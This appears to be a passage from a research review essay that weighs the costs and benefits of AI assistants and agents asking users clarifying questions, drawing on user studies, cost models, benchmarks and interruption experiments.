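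The team then ran a randomised comparison in which 130 people each discussed a health question of their own with two assistants for at least three minutes. One was unmodified Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other was a version trained to ask for context. Participants preferred the second for helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, how well it fitted their situation and, more surprisingly, efficiency.

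That assistant also displayed its best answer so far in a column beside the questions, so users didn't have to wait for all the questions before seeing an answer. The result supports asking and answering together, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the questions, because the two assistants differed in both training and layout.

Professionals at work can also resolve questions quickly. *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026) reports on healthcare staff who used a chat assistant to query a clinical database in ordinary language. When they phrased a query freely, the assistant asked for clarification 24.8% of the time. Of 42 such exchanges, 40 were resolved, 36 of them after a single round.

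*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on ordinary chat. In it, 180 participants each worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds, renting a flat or planning a trip to New York. Each participant sent a prewritten request with a list of requirements. Half got an answer straight away, and half first answered two questions about their preferences, each with two options.

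Participants who answered questions felt better understood than the other group (an average of 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.9) and were more satisfied (5.3, compared with 4.9). Only 17% agreed that answering took extra effort. Those who answered questions asked for changes based on personal preference after 11% of the assistant's answers, compared with 19% in the other group, so the questions replaced some later corrections.

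Users who were asked the two questions also spent less time on each answer: 55 seconds reading it instead of 81, and 60 seconds deciding whether to use it instead of 81. That saves about 46 seconds per answer. Zheng and colleagues left out the time users spent on the questions, so users finished sooner only if the two questions took less than about 46 seconds.

### Present but busy

A programmer using an AI agent in the code editor is present but must leave other work to answer a question. Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, studied this situation with 18 computer science students, who each wrote three small Python programs with three versions of an assistant built on GPT-4. The first version responded only to requests. The second also offered help, commented on code or edited it on its own initiative. The third did all of this, showed a moving cursor and a short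 status message, and let students attach conversations to particular lines of code.

Students took just under 17 minutes per task on average, with no significant difference between versions of the assistant. However, they needed only 19.8 and 18.7 seconds to read and use a response from the two versions that took the initiative, compared with 34.5 seconds for the first version. They were no faster at telling the assistant what they wanted.

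Students saved about 15 seconds per exchange but finished no sooner, and they felt much more disrupted. On a seven-point scale, they rated disruption at 1.56 for the first version, 4.61 for the second and 3.78 for the third. The third version's visible cursor and attached conversations may have helped, but the difference between the second and third versions was not statistically significant.

Pu and colleagues used six rules to identify when the agent might step in. A language model then analyzed the code to determine whether the agent should act.

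| Moment | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds without activity | Students were often thinking hard and preferred to ask for help themselves |
| Finishing a block of code | 107 interventions; students ignored about half |
| Running the program | 102 interventions; students engaged with 66.7% |
| Pasting several lines | Students engaged with 73.1%, the highest rate |
| Writing a comment | 78 interventions; students engaged with 69.2%, but some had only been writing notes to themselves |
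| Selecting code for 15 seconds | Some students select code only to focus on it |

Students engaged with 53% of the 398 interventions, ignored 35% and found 12% disruptive. Boundaries between steps were generally good times to intervene, which fits Adamczyk and Bailey's earlier experiment. The exception was when a student had just finished a block of code, largely because the agent's messages then often offered little beyond acknowledging the code and asking whether the student needed more help.

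The rate of disruption also depended on the stage of the work. Debugging accounted for 26% of all exchanges but only 7% of disruptions, probably because students who had just run a failing program wanted help. The rate was not unusually high when students were writing new code, which Pu and colleagues single out as the most disrupted stage. That stage had 33% of disruptions but also 38% of exchanges. The stages other than writing, debugging and restructuring code together had 58% of disruptions and only 30% of exchanges.

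Most of these interventions were offers or edits, so the study is better evidence about timing than about the value of clarifying questions. The agent did ask for permission. Students liked being able to approve or stop its work, but sometimes had to confirm changes as small as a new variable name.

### Are questions in chat nearly free?

The claim that questions are little burden to a user who is present depends on four premises: the user has nothing else to do, answering is easy, the user is willing to answer, and the question has no effect beyond the information it provides. The programming study shows that the first premise can easily be false, since a person can be looking at the same screen as the assistant and still be in the middle of something.

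The second premise has better support, at least for short questions with clear options. Few of Zheng and colleagues' participants found answering effortful, and the healthcare staff usually needed only one round. But users can still answer easy questions incorrectly. In an earlier online experiment on product search, *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou and others, 2020), 12–17% of users' answers contradicted the description of the product they were looking for.

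That experiment is also relevant to the objection that users ignore questions or give up, because most people kept answering until they reached the product. Participants answered 11 to 21 questions on average, and some stopped because they were tired or the questions were irrelevant. In the web search study, people ignored about three-quarters of the low-quality questions, but they lost almost nothing by doing so because the results were on the same page, whereas a user who ignores a question in a chat may get no answer.

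How often people abandon a real chat because the assistant asks them questions is unclear. Participants in the chat experiments had signed up to complete a session, and those in Zheng and colleagues' experiment had to answer both questions before they saw a reply. An assistant can reduce the risk of people leaving by giving a provisional answer along with its question, as Google's health assistant did.

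The fourth premise is the weakest. Zheng and colleagues planted a mistake in two of the three answers each participant saw, and each mistake broke a displayed requirement. Participants who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% for those who had not. Users don't reliably catch mistakes even when the evidence is on the screen, and being asked questions made them less likely to ask for changes.

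The effect was strongest in the parts of the answer that the questions had covered. Participants accepted 60% of answers unchanged when the mistake was in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. In one scenario, a smart lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant asked whether the user wanted to install it personally and respected that choice, but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. The exchange may have made the matter feel settled, or seeing their own choice reflected in the answer may have made it look right to participants. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

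Questions may still reduce the number of mistakes users accept if they lead to better answers. At these acceptance rates, questions would have to cut the share of faulty answers by at least a quarter to keep that number from rising. Zheng and colleagues kept the share of faulty answers the same in both groups, so they didn't test whether questions reduce it. They suggest that assistants run extra checks on the parts of an answer that follow from their questions.

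## Questions from agents that work while the user is away

A user who hands an agent three hours of work will probably spend that time on something else. A question then makes the user switch tasks, and the agent may also have to stop work until the reply arrives. Guessing is riskier too, because nobody is there to notice a mistake. This situation is becoming more common. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent is working on its own for longer.

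### Stall cost

The stall cost depends on how long the user takes to reply and how much the delay matters:

stall cost = expected response delay × value of the agent's time

The value of the agent's time means how much worse off the user is if the work finishes a minute later. If the user would give up half a minute of their own time to have the result a minute sooner, a minute of the agent's time is worth half a minute of the user's.

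In the sales example, the agent's expected loss from guessing the quarter is 36 minutes. Suppose the agent notices the ambiguity just after the user has left for a two-hour meeting. If it asks and waits, the stall cost is 120 × 0.5 = 60 minutes. Switching back to the job takes the user another 5 minutes, so asking loses 65 minutes in total, compared with an expected 36 for guessing. If the agent had asked a few minutes earlier, before the user left, the question would have taken one minute.

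Even this comparison overstates the case for asking, because a repeated run is also a delay. If each minute of delay counts as half a minute lost, the expected loss would be only 18 minutes.

Asking and waiting would be worthwhile if the agent could expect a reply within about an hour, or if a minute of delay mattered less to the user than losing about a quarter of a minute of their own time. Someone who doesn't need the slides until tomorrow may lose nothing from a two-hour pause. Deployments vary widely in how much delay they tolerate. According to *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 17% had no defined limit on how long the agent could take, and some agents process requests in hourly or overnight batches. Developers of voice systems, by contrast, called delay their biggest challenge.

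An average reply time can also hide a better option. Suppose the user replies after 5 minutes 80% of the time and after nearly ten hours otherwise, which also averages two hours. The agent could wait 5 minutes and, if no reply has come, withdraw the question and guess. The expected loss is then about 14 minutes, compared with 65 for waiting as long as it takes. Of those 14 minutes, 2.5 come from the short stall, 4 from switching, and about 7 from the remaining risk of a wrong guess.

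### Ways to keep working

Suppose the user has also left the agent 90 minutes of other work that doesn't depend on the quarter, such as tidying a customer list. Suppose too that the agent can take every date in the slides from a single setting, so correcting the quarter takes 30 minutes instead of three hours. With a reply due in two hours, the options compare as follows.

| What the agent does | Expected cost (minutes) | Calculation |
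|---|---|---|
| Asks and waits | 65 | 5 + half of 120 |
| Guesses | 36 | 20% of 180 |
| Posts the question and continues on its guess | 29 | 5 + 20% of 120 |
| Posts the question, does the other work, then waits | 20 | 5 + half of 30 |
| Posts the question, does the other work, then continues on its guess | 11 | 5 + 20% of 30 |
| Records its assumption and keeps the dates easy to change | 7 | 1 + 20% of 30 |

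If an agent keeps working after it asks a question, it wastes at most the work it does before the user replies. Doing work that doesn't depend on the answer helps because it fills most of the wait.

In the last row, most of the saving comes from the single date setting. A note saying "I assumed the calendar quarter" takes the user a minute to read and doesn't shorten a repeated run. But the 36-minute figure holds only if the user notices a mistake, and someone who was away when the agent made it may not. The note makes the user much more likely to notice.

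Some wrong guesses are harder to correct because later work depends on them. If an agent building an application guesses wrong about which database to use, much of what it builds afterwards may need changing, even if it left a note about the guess.

Models differ in how often they tell the user what they assumed. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models three times on each of 86 everyday tasks, with a language model playing the user. The larger GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen's and Google's models often filled in missing details without asking or saying so. In one of the paper's examples, a user who relies on public transport books accommodation from a travel plan, then discovers that the plan assumes a car. A language model also labelled the models' behaviour, and its labels matched those of the majority of human annotators in 84% of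 the cases they checked.

### Why an agent with other work may ask sooner

An agent can also look for the answer itself, for example in old emails or earlier reports. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent's choice between searching, asking and doing other work. In each time period, the user is available with probability a, so a question waits 1/a periods on average. Each period of delay costs w, each search costs c, and each answer costs the user η (eta), with a separate cost for notifying the user. A question stays pending while the agent works or searches, and the agent withdraws it if a search succeeds.

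If an agent has posted its question and has no other work, it should keep searching while the user is unavailable as long as

q · (η + w/a) > c,

where q is the chance that the next search succeeds. The term w/a is the stall cost, the expected wait multiplied by the cost of each period. If w and η are both 1, the user is available half the time and a search costs 0.1, the agent should keep searching until the chance of success falls below about 3%.

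Wang and colleagues show that having other work can be a reason for an agent to ask its question sooner. In one case, a single search has a 50% chance of finding the answer. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if that fails, but an agent with one period of other work should ask immediately. The user may answer while it works, whereas searching would use up time it needs for the work. The chance that the user has to answer rises from 50% to 75%.

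Letting agents withdraw their questions can have the same effect. In the same case, it lowers the total cost by about 1%, from 3.60 to 3.55, but the user answers 50% more questions. That trade is not worthwhile if the model sets the cost of the user's attention even slightly too low. In the wider range of settings that Wang and colleagues examined, withdrawal always lowered the cost, and it increased the number of answers in 19–40% of them.

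The model does not include the option of acting on a guess, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation. In the sales example, the two lowest-cost options both involve a guess, so an agent that followed the model would ask more often than it should.

### Actions that can't be undone

Suppose the agent's last step is to email the slides to investors, and sending the wrong figures would take ten hours to fix. The expected loss from guessing rises from 36 minutes to 156, so even asking and waiting is now better than guessing.

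Instead of waiting at the start, the agent can post the question, build the slides for the more likely quarter and hold back only the email. The user replies after two hours, when the slides still need at least another hour. The expected loss is therefore 29 minutes, the same as without the email. If the user never replies, the email never goes out, which may be a serious problem but is easier to reverse than a false report.

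*Nexus* (2026) describes software for running agents in which an agent can retrieve records while it waits for a confirmation, but has to hold any action that needs consent. The paper also warns that cancelling a wait on one machine doesn't prove that an action on another has stopped.

Written guidance for agents also emphasizes reversibility. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that agents always get approval before deleting files, sending emails or making purchases, but generally read files and search the web without it. OpenAI's rules for its models, quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), tell the assistant to weigh the cost of a wrong assumption against the cost of asking. The rules suggest that stating an assumption the user can correct may work better than asking a trivial question, and they give a financial transaction as an example of a mistake that is hard to reverse.

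A user may approve an action without checking the assumption behind it. Someone who sees "Send the slides to investors?" may agree without checking which quarter the slides cover. The agent could show its assumption in the request by asking, "Send the slides, which cover January to March, to investors?"

### Runs too short to leave

Many agent runs last only a minute or two, so the user isn't fully present or fully away. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) call these intervals micro-waits. They interviewed 12 people at a large technology company, nearly all of whom used agents several times a day. Ten often watched the agent work, although many found its running record hard to follow. Eleven reported switching to other work, and seven reported using their phones or social media. Participants found it hard to choose between watching and doing something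 else because they couldn't tell how long a run would take.

The researchers then tested a side panel called Sidecar with 16 people, also from a large technology company. The panel lists choices that the user's instructions left open and the agent made itself. It also suggests ideas and answers questions, but can't change the agent's work. Eight participants made short videos and eight built small web applications. Each participant did one task with the panel and one without, spending about 15 minutes on each.

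| | Without the panel | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Waits recorded | 56 | 63 |
| Median wait (seconds) | 76 | 72 |
| Waits in which the user left the agent's tab | 26 | 7 |
| Share of waiting time spent on other tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Feeling of fragmented attention (median, 1–7) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Progress made during waits (median, 1–7) | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand (median, 1–7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

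While the agent was still working, six participants used the panel to catch a choice they didn't want. This supports showing assumptions during a run instead of only at the end, even though reading them took effort and mental demand rose.

Someone who turns to email while an agent works is still keeping track of the agent, because it may finish, get stuck or need an answer at any moment. Pu and colleagues therefore doubt that waiting for an agent fits the classical picture of interruption, in which a person leaves one task for another and the main difficulty is getting back into the first. Six participants described having to break off their side task to go back to the agent.

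If this is right, the 5-minute switching time in the sales example understates the burden on the user, because the possibility of a question takes up attention before one arrives, even if the agent never asks. An agent that could promise not to need the user before three o'clock might remove much of this extra burden. Pu and colleagues did not test such a promise, and their predictions of how long runs would last were not accurate enough.

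Their evidence for divided attention comes mostly from what participants said. They didn't measure how quickly people got back to work, so their results don't contradict the laboratory experiments that did. The tasks were also short and assigned, and five participants said novelty had affected how engaged they were.

### Several agents, one person

People can use a long wait to start another agent. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, measured how common this is among users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. The researchers are OpenAI employees and contractors. They counted the most agents each person ran at once during the week before 11 June 2026, ignoring overlaps of 30 seconds or less.

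Among people using Codex, 63.9% of those with a personal account and 67.4% of those with a business account never ran two agents at once that week. In both groups, most of the rest never ran more than two at once. Among OpenAI's own workers, only 10.7% never ran agents in parallel, and 28.6% had five or more running at once at some point. OpenAI places no limit on its workers' use and encourages them to share techniques, so the authors don't consider them typical.

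Agents' running time differed greatly even within OpenAI. The median employee using Codex on 11 June had agents working for 2.5 hours in total, while employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. Johnston and colleagues excluded gaps of more than 30 minutes, and agents spent many of those gaps waiting for the user, so these figures don't measure how long agents were stalled.

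Agents running in parallel share one user's attention. If each agent asks one question an hour and each question takes five minutes to deal with, six agents take up half the user's time and twelve take up all of it. Well before that point, questions start to queue, and the time each agent spends stalled includes the time the user spends on the others.

Users may also fail to notice a question. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly ran several coding agents, most often three at once. Participants missed moments when an agent had stalled or needed input, and lost track of which agent was doing what. One participant who ran five or six agents described answering their questions almost constantly.

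The researchers then gave 16 developers a tool that helped plan parallel work, logged what each agent did and showed which one needed attention. In short coding tasks, the developers completed work 63% faster with the tool and supervised about one more agent at peak. They didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. The tool combined several features, so the gain can't be attributed to faster answers alone.

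Users should sometimes answer a less urgent question first. In an example from Wang and colleagues, task A is urgent and has a 75% chance of finding its answer in the records, while task B is less urgent and has a 10% chance. If these are the only two tasks, the user should answer A first. If there is also a task C, which is the least urgent and can get its answer only from the user, the user should answer B first. A will probably find its own answer in the meantime, which leaves the user free to answer C. Answering B first lowers the total cost by about 4%.

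Wang and colleagues designed a method that estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. On 864 artificial sets of three or four tasks, it cost 18% less on average than always asking, but only 1.1% less than a simpler method in which each agent weighed its own search and waiting costs and ignored the competition for the user. In a separate test, the advantage over the simpler method grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. Most Codex users outside OpenAI never have more than two agents running at once, so they would probably gain little from this kind of coordination.

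These tests simulated the user with a simple rule that answered one question at a time and was available at random. Real people may check in, answer several questions together and leave, which would shorten the queue.

### Permission requests and habit

An agent's permission requests queue up alongside its questions. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. That rate doesn't show whether users read them, because if 97% of the commands are harmless, a user who reads every request carefully will also approve 97%. Anthropic concluded that many users probably click without reading, though it acknowledges that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

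Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers comes closer to measuring habituation, which here means becoming less likely to catch a dangerous command after seeing many harmless ones. During each session, a request to run a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary one. Testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

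The decline fits habituation, but testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so habituation explains only a small part of the problem. Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the position of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the testers who had seen 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful.

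All these figures come from Anthropic, which published them to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with its own automatic check. In its data, users also reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. They may read plans more carefully than commands, or plans may give them more to disagree with. Either way, the 97% figure is a poor guide to how people would respond to a question about what they want.

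## Asking at the start or during the task

An agent that will need several answers can ask for them all before it starts, or ask for each one when it needs it. Some questions asked at the start will turn out not to matter, because the agent doesn't yet know what the work will involve. Questions asked during the task are better chosen, but the user has to stop doing something else to answer each one.

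### When batching pays

Batching means putting several questions to the user at once. Suppose it takes the user K minutes to switch to the agent's job and back, and a minutes to answer one question. If the agent asks n questions separately during the work, the user spends n(K + a) minutes. If it asks m questions together at the start, the user switches only once and spends K + ma minutes. Asking at the start saves the user time if

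K + ma < n(K + a), or m − n < (n − 1)K/a.

Here m − n is the number of surplus questions, which the agent would never have asked if it had waited. Batching saves n − 1 switches, and the formula gives the number of surplus answers that would offset that saving.

Suppose a job turns out to need four answers, but the agent would have to ask ten questions at the start to cover them. Each answer takes the user a minute. The user also has to switch from other work, once if the agent asks all ten questions together and four times if it asks the four separately during the task. If each switch takes 5 minutes, asking at the start takes 15 minutes of the user's time and asking during the task takes 24. If each switch takes 1 minute, the totals are 11 and 8 minutes. They are equal when each switch takes 2 minutes.

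For a user who is waiting in a chat, K is close to zero, so even one unnecessary question makes a list worse than asking one question at a time. Asking one at a time also lets the agent use each answer to choose the next question. If the user wants sales figures for only one region, the agent can skip its questions about the others.

K is larger when the user has left, and an agent that waits for each reply delays the job every time it asks. If replies take two hours, asking four questions separately delays the job by eight hours, while asking them together in one list delays it by two.

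Questions are least disruptive just after the user has given the task. The user is still at the screen, remembers the request and hasn't started anything else, so even the single switch takes almost no time. In the example, this lowers the break-even switching time from 2 minutes to 1.5.

At the start, there is also no work that depends on a guess. If the agent in the sales example asks about the quarter 90 minutes into its run, it has a 20% chance of having to redo those 90 minutes, an expected loss of 18 minutes of running time.

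Like Dong and colleagues' cost model, the formula assigns the same cost to every question, which makes long lists look slightly better than they are. It also assumes that the list includes all four necessary questions, but the experiments suggest that an agent often can't think of them before it starts.

### Giving agents the answer at different points

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much less useful an answer is when it arrives late. They tested 84 incomplete tasks from the LHAW benchmark in more than 6,000 runs with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, for some tasks, DeepSeek V3.2. Each task lacked one or more of four kinds of information: the goal (what to deliver), the input (where to find the data), a constraint (a rule or limit), or context.

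The agents could not ask questions. Instead, the researchers inserted a message with the missing detail, worded like an afterthought from the user: "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." It arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the same model needed when it had the complete request. For comparison, the agents also did each task with the complete request and with no message.

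The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. A case is one model working on one task. MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks that use tools such as file systems and databases, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real software.

| Missing information | Complete request | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | No message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal (18 cases) | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
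| MCP-Atlas, input (28) | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal (21) | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input (24) | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint (31) | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10% of the way through the task was almost as good as having it from the beginning. By 30%, about three-quarters of the benefit was gone. One task was to provide data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, and agents given no further information produced JSON, a format for programs. Agents that learned at 10% that the user wanted CSV produced it from the start. When they learned this at 50%, two of the three models in this example had to discard three to five actions, and by 90% all three had finished the job in the wrong format.

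These runs were only 6 to 20 actions long, so "10%" means after the first or second action, and "30%" means after the sixth at the latest. The result is a good reason to settle the goal before doing anything else, but it doesn't show that an agent on a three-hour job can safely wait 18 minutes (10% of the job) before asking.

The MCP-Atlas figures give little support to Gulati and colleagues' conclusion that input information keeps its value until about halfway through the task. They explain, plausibly, that an agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records may find it by looking through the database. But the message raised success from 33% to 46% when it came 10% of the way through, and only to 36% when it came at 30% or 50%. That three-point gain is less than one case in 28. Input information therefore lost about three-quarters of its benefit by 30%, just as goal information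 did.

The decline was much slower on SWE-Bench Pro for both goals and inputs, so the kind of task seems to matter at least as much as the kind of information.

A third group of tasks, set in a simulated company, was too hard to give a conclusive result. Agents succeeded in at most 29% of cases even with the complete request, and the timing of goal information made no reliable difference.

### How bad is a late answer?

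The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. The results on SWE-Bench Pro contradict this. When the agent learned of a constraint 90% of the way through the task, it succeeded in 68% of cases, compared with 56% when it never learned of it. At both 70% and 90%, the agent did better with each of the four kinds of information than with no message. On MCP-Atlas, late goal information made almost no difference, and the clearest drop, for input information at 90%, was about two cases.

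Some of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks needed only one action, so all five messages arrived at the same moment, including those meant to arrive late. Gulati and colleagues kept those tasks, which makes the decline look less steep than it was. Agents also sometimes did better with an early message than with the complete request, perhaps because a separate message is more noticeable than the same words inside a long request.

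The samples are also small. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the message significantly improved success only when the missing detail was critical, concerned a goal or constraint, and was supplied no later than 30% of the way through the run. For most tasks, the experiment can't reliably show whether late answers help somewhat, do nothing or do harm.

Learning about a constraint late can plausibly do harm if the agent patches work it should redo. In one task, the request for a budget report left out that all figures should be in thousands. Agents that learned this halfway through tried to rescale the figures they had already written and sometimes introduced rounding errors.

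Gulati and colleagues explain the loss of value through commitment, the share of the agent's actions that depended on the missing detail. In their model, with t standing for the moment the answer arrives,

value at t ≤ value at the start × (1 − commitment at t).

The idea is sensible, but the definition of commitment has two problems. It measures commitment as a share of the actions taken so far. If an agent's first action depends on the goal, commitment is already 100%, and the formula gives the answer no value even though only one action needs redoing. Measuring commitment as a share of the whole run would avoid this. The formula also treats every committed action as permanent, but an agent can often rewrite a file or rerun a query.

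Gulati and colleagues also measured what share of the agent's actions before the message were ones it didn't take when it had the complete request. In the simulated company, this share rose from zero when the message came at the 10% point to 22% when it came at the 90% point. On MCP-Atlas, it rose from 38% to 53%. They treat these figures as upper limits on waste, because some of the extra actions taught the agent something useful.

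### When the models chose the moment

In a further 300 sessions in the simulated company, 100 for each of three models, the models could ask a simulated user for the missing detail at any point. They were told that critical information might be missing and that they should ask for it.

GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. It once asked whether to use the first quarter of the financial year or the calendar year, which is almost the same question as in the sales example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of its sessions, at most once per session and on average halfway through, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

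GPT-5.2 asked more often and slightly earlier than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but succeeded in 3% of its sessions, compared with 11% for Claude. The models differ in too many other ways to infer much about the effect of their questions.

Gulati and colleagues write in the abstract that no model asked at the best time for any kind of information, but in the body they place GPT-5.2's average within the useful period for inputs. They derived the best time to ask about goals from all three sets of tasks together, although the timing of goal information had no clear effect in the simulated company. The models asked late by the standard of short tool tasks, but it is unclear whether asking earlier would have helped them in these sessions.

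Neither part of the study accounted for the burden of interrupting the user. The inserted messages arrived without a question, and the simulated user was always available. Because unnecessary questions carried no penalty, the curves measure how much an answer helps, but not whether that help justifies the interruption. The researchers' advice to settle goals within the first few actions still fits the batching formula, because the user is also most likely to be present then.

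Newer models have replaced all four models tested. How quickly an answer loses value may change less than how often models ask, because work based on a wrong goal has to be redone whichever model did it. But a late answer would lose less value with models that recover more easily from mistakes.

### Gaps that appear only once work has begun

In some tasks, the agent has no reason to ask until something goes wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) gives an example of an agent that tries to use a tool, fails because the request left out a detail, and only then asks for it.

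*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks built around gaps of this sort, half of them software repairs and half questions to answer from a database. Experts in each field edited the tasks so that each contained three to five gaps, 1,131 in all. A necessary value is missing in 42% of the gaps, the request is ambiguous in 36%, and two instructions contradict each other in 22%.

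For example, a request for database records with a high "overall" rating looks complete until the agent opens the database and finds seven rating columns with similar names.

The researchers kept only tasks that agents almost never solved without help, and that at least one model usually solved when it had all the missing information. Agents could ask any number of questions. A language model played the user. If a question targeted a piece of the missing information, it gave the prepared answer, and otherwise it replied only "irrelevant question." This simulated user therefore never volunteered information or got impatient.

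Trinh and colleagues tested whether the gaps were visible at the start by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without access to the database or the notes that came with it. The model could still ask questions, but it found only 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had access to both. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which often appear in the request itself.

The 11% figure shows how badly a list of questions can fail when the agent writes it from the request alone. Such an agent would ask its ten questions, use up the user's goodwill, and still have to ask again for most of the information it needs. The figure is not an estimate for ordinary requests, because Trinh and colleagues designed these gaps to emerge during the work.

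### Scoring the questions

Trinh and colleagues score an agent's questions with a measure called Ask-F1. It combines recall, the share of gaps for which the agent asked a relevant question, with precision, the share of its questions that were relevant:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Ask-F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is under 15%.

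The table gives results for six of the ten models on the leaderboard, averaged over both types of task. A task counts as solved if at least one of the model's three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Tasks solved | Gaps found | Questions that were relevant | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27% | 50% | 36% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 49% | 40% | 44% |
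| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 48% | 39% | 43% |
| Kimi-k2.6 | 15% | 29% | 62% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 25% | 53% | 34% |

Trinh and colleagues tested four models with all the missing information supplied, and they solved 86–91% of the database tasks and 67–85% of the software tasks. So the models could do most of the work when they had the information, but when it wasn't supplied, they didn't find out what they needed to know. GPT-5.4 asked fewer than two questions per task, although the average task had nearly four missing pieces of information. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, and nearly two-thirds of them were irrelevant.

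Ask-F1 is a questionable guide to how much an agent should ask. Suppose a task has four gaps. An agent that asks ten questions and finds all four gaps scores 57%. An agent that asks only two questions, both relevant, scores 67%, even though it can't complete the task without filling the other two gaps. Ask-F1 gives precision and recall equal weight for every user, but under the batching formula, a wasted question matters less when each interruption is very disruptive and the agent can ask everything at once.

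The precision figures can still give a rough idea of when a list would save the user time. At 53% precision, an agent needs to ask seven or eight questions to get four useful answers. If each answer takes one minute, the list saves time when switching takes more than about 1.2 minutes. At 36%, the agent needs 11 questions, and switching has to take more than about 2.4 minutes. These estimates are optimistic because the models asked their questions during the work, when they knew more than they would at the start.

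The scoring also discourages asking about several gaps in one message, because the simulated user answers at most one of them. Real people usually answer every part of a message that they understand, so an agent trained for this benchmark could learn to send four messages when one would be enough.

Trinh and colleagues trained a model, Qwen3 32B, on a related reward. The model gained 0.3 points for each relevant question and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, with a bonus at the end for the share of gaps it had found. Its questions improved and it solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its results on software tasks, and vice versa. Even without the bonus, asking raises the expected reward whenever a question has more than a one-in-four chance of being relevant. That threshold may suit a colleague at the next desk, but it is low for someone who needs five minutes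 to switch tasks.

### Letting people choose when to answer

Neither benchmark included a person who was busy with something else. In *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002), 36 people played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from a building. Each diplomat had to bounce three times before reaching safety. During each four-and-a-half-minute round, the computer also presented 80 short matching puzzles, which covered the game while it kept running.

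Every participant tried four ways of receiving the puzzles:

- **Immediate:** each puzzle appeared as soon as it was due.
- **Negotiated:** a brief flash announced a new puzzle, and the participant decided when to open it.
- **Mediated:** the computer held puzzles back until few diplomats were in the air, unless too many had piled up.
- **Scheduled:** puzzles appeared every 25 seconds, along with any others that had built up.

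Negotiation produced the best performance overall. Immediate interruption got the puzzles done slightly more promptly, so McFarlane recommends it when small delays matter. As an illustration, he gives the scores of one participant, who saved 65 diplomats with negotiated interruptions, 46 with either immediate or mediated ones, 39 with scheduled ones, and 80 with no puzzles at all.

The mediated version is the closest to a system that estimates when the user is free. It used a simple count of diplomats in the air, and a better estimate might have improved the results. But participants could also see things the count left out, such as which diplomat was about to land.

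McFarlane asked people how well they cope with interruptions and compared their answers on skill and experience with their performance in every condition. He found no strong correlations, and he thinks people probably can't report these abilities accurately.

Unlike these puzzles, an agent's question rarely competes for attention with a game that can't be paused, and it doesn't usually arrive every three seconds. McFarlane's scheduled condition was also a poor model of batching in an office, since 25 seconds is hardly enough time to settle into a task.

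The best evidence on longer intervals comes from phone notifications. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment with 237 people in India. After a week of normal use, an app controlled their notifications for two weeks, delivering them as usual, every hour, three times a day (9am, 3pm and 9pm), or never. Participants could still open any app to check for messages, and they filled in a survey each evening. All rows but the last use a scale from 1 to 7.

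| | As usual | Hourly | Three times a day | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt interrupted by notifications | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Found it easy to concentrate | 4.6 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Felt stressed | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
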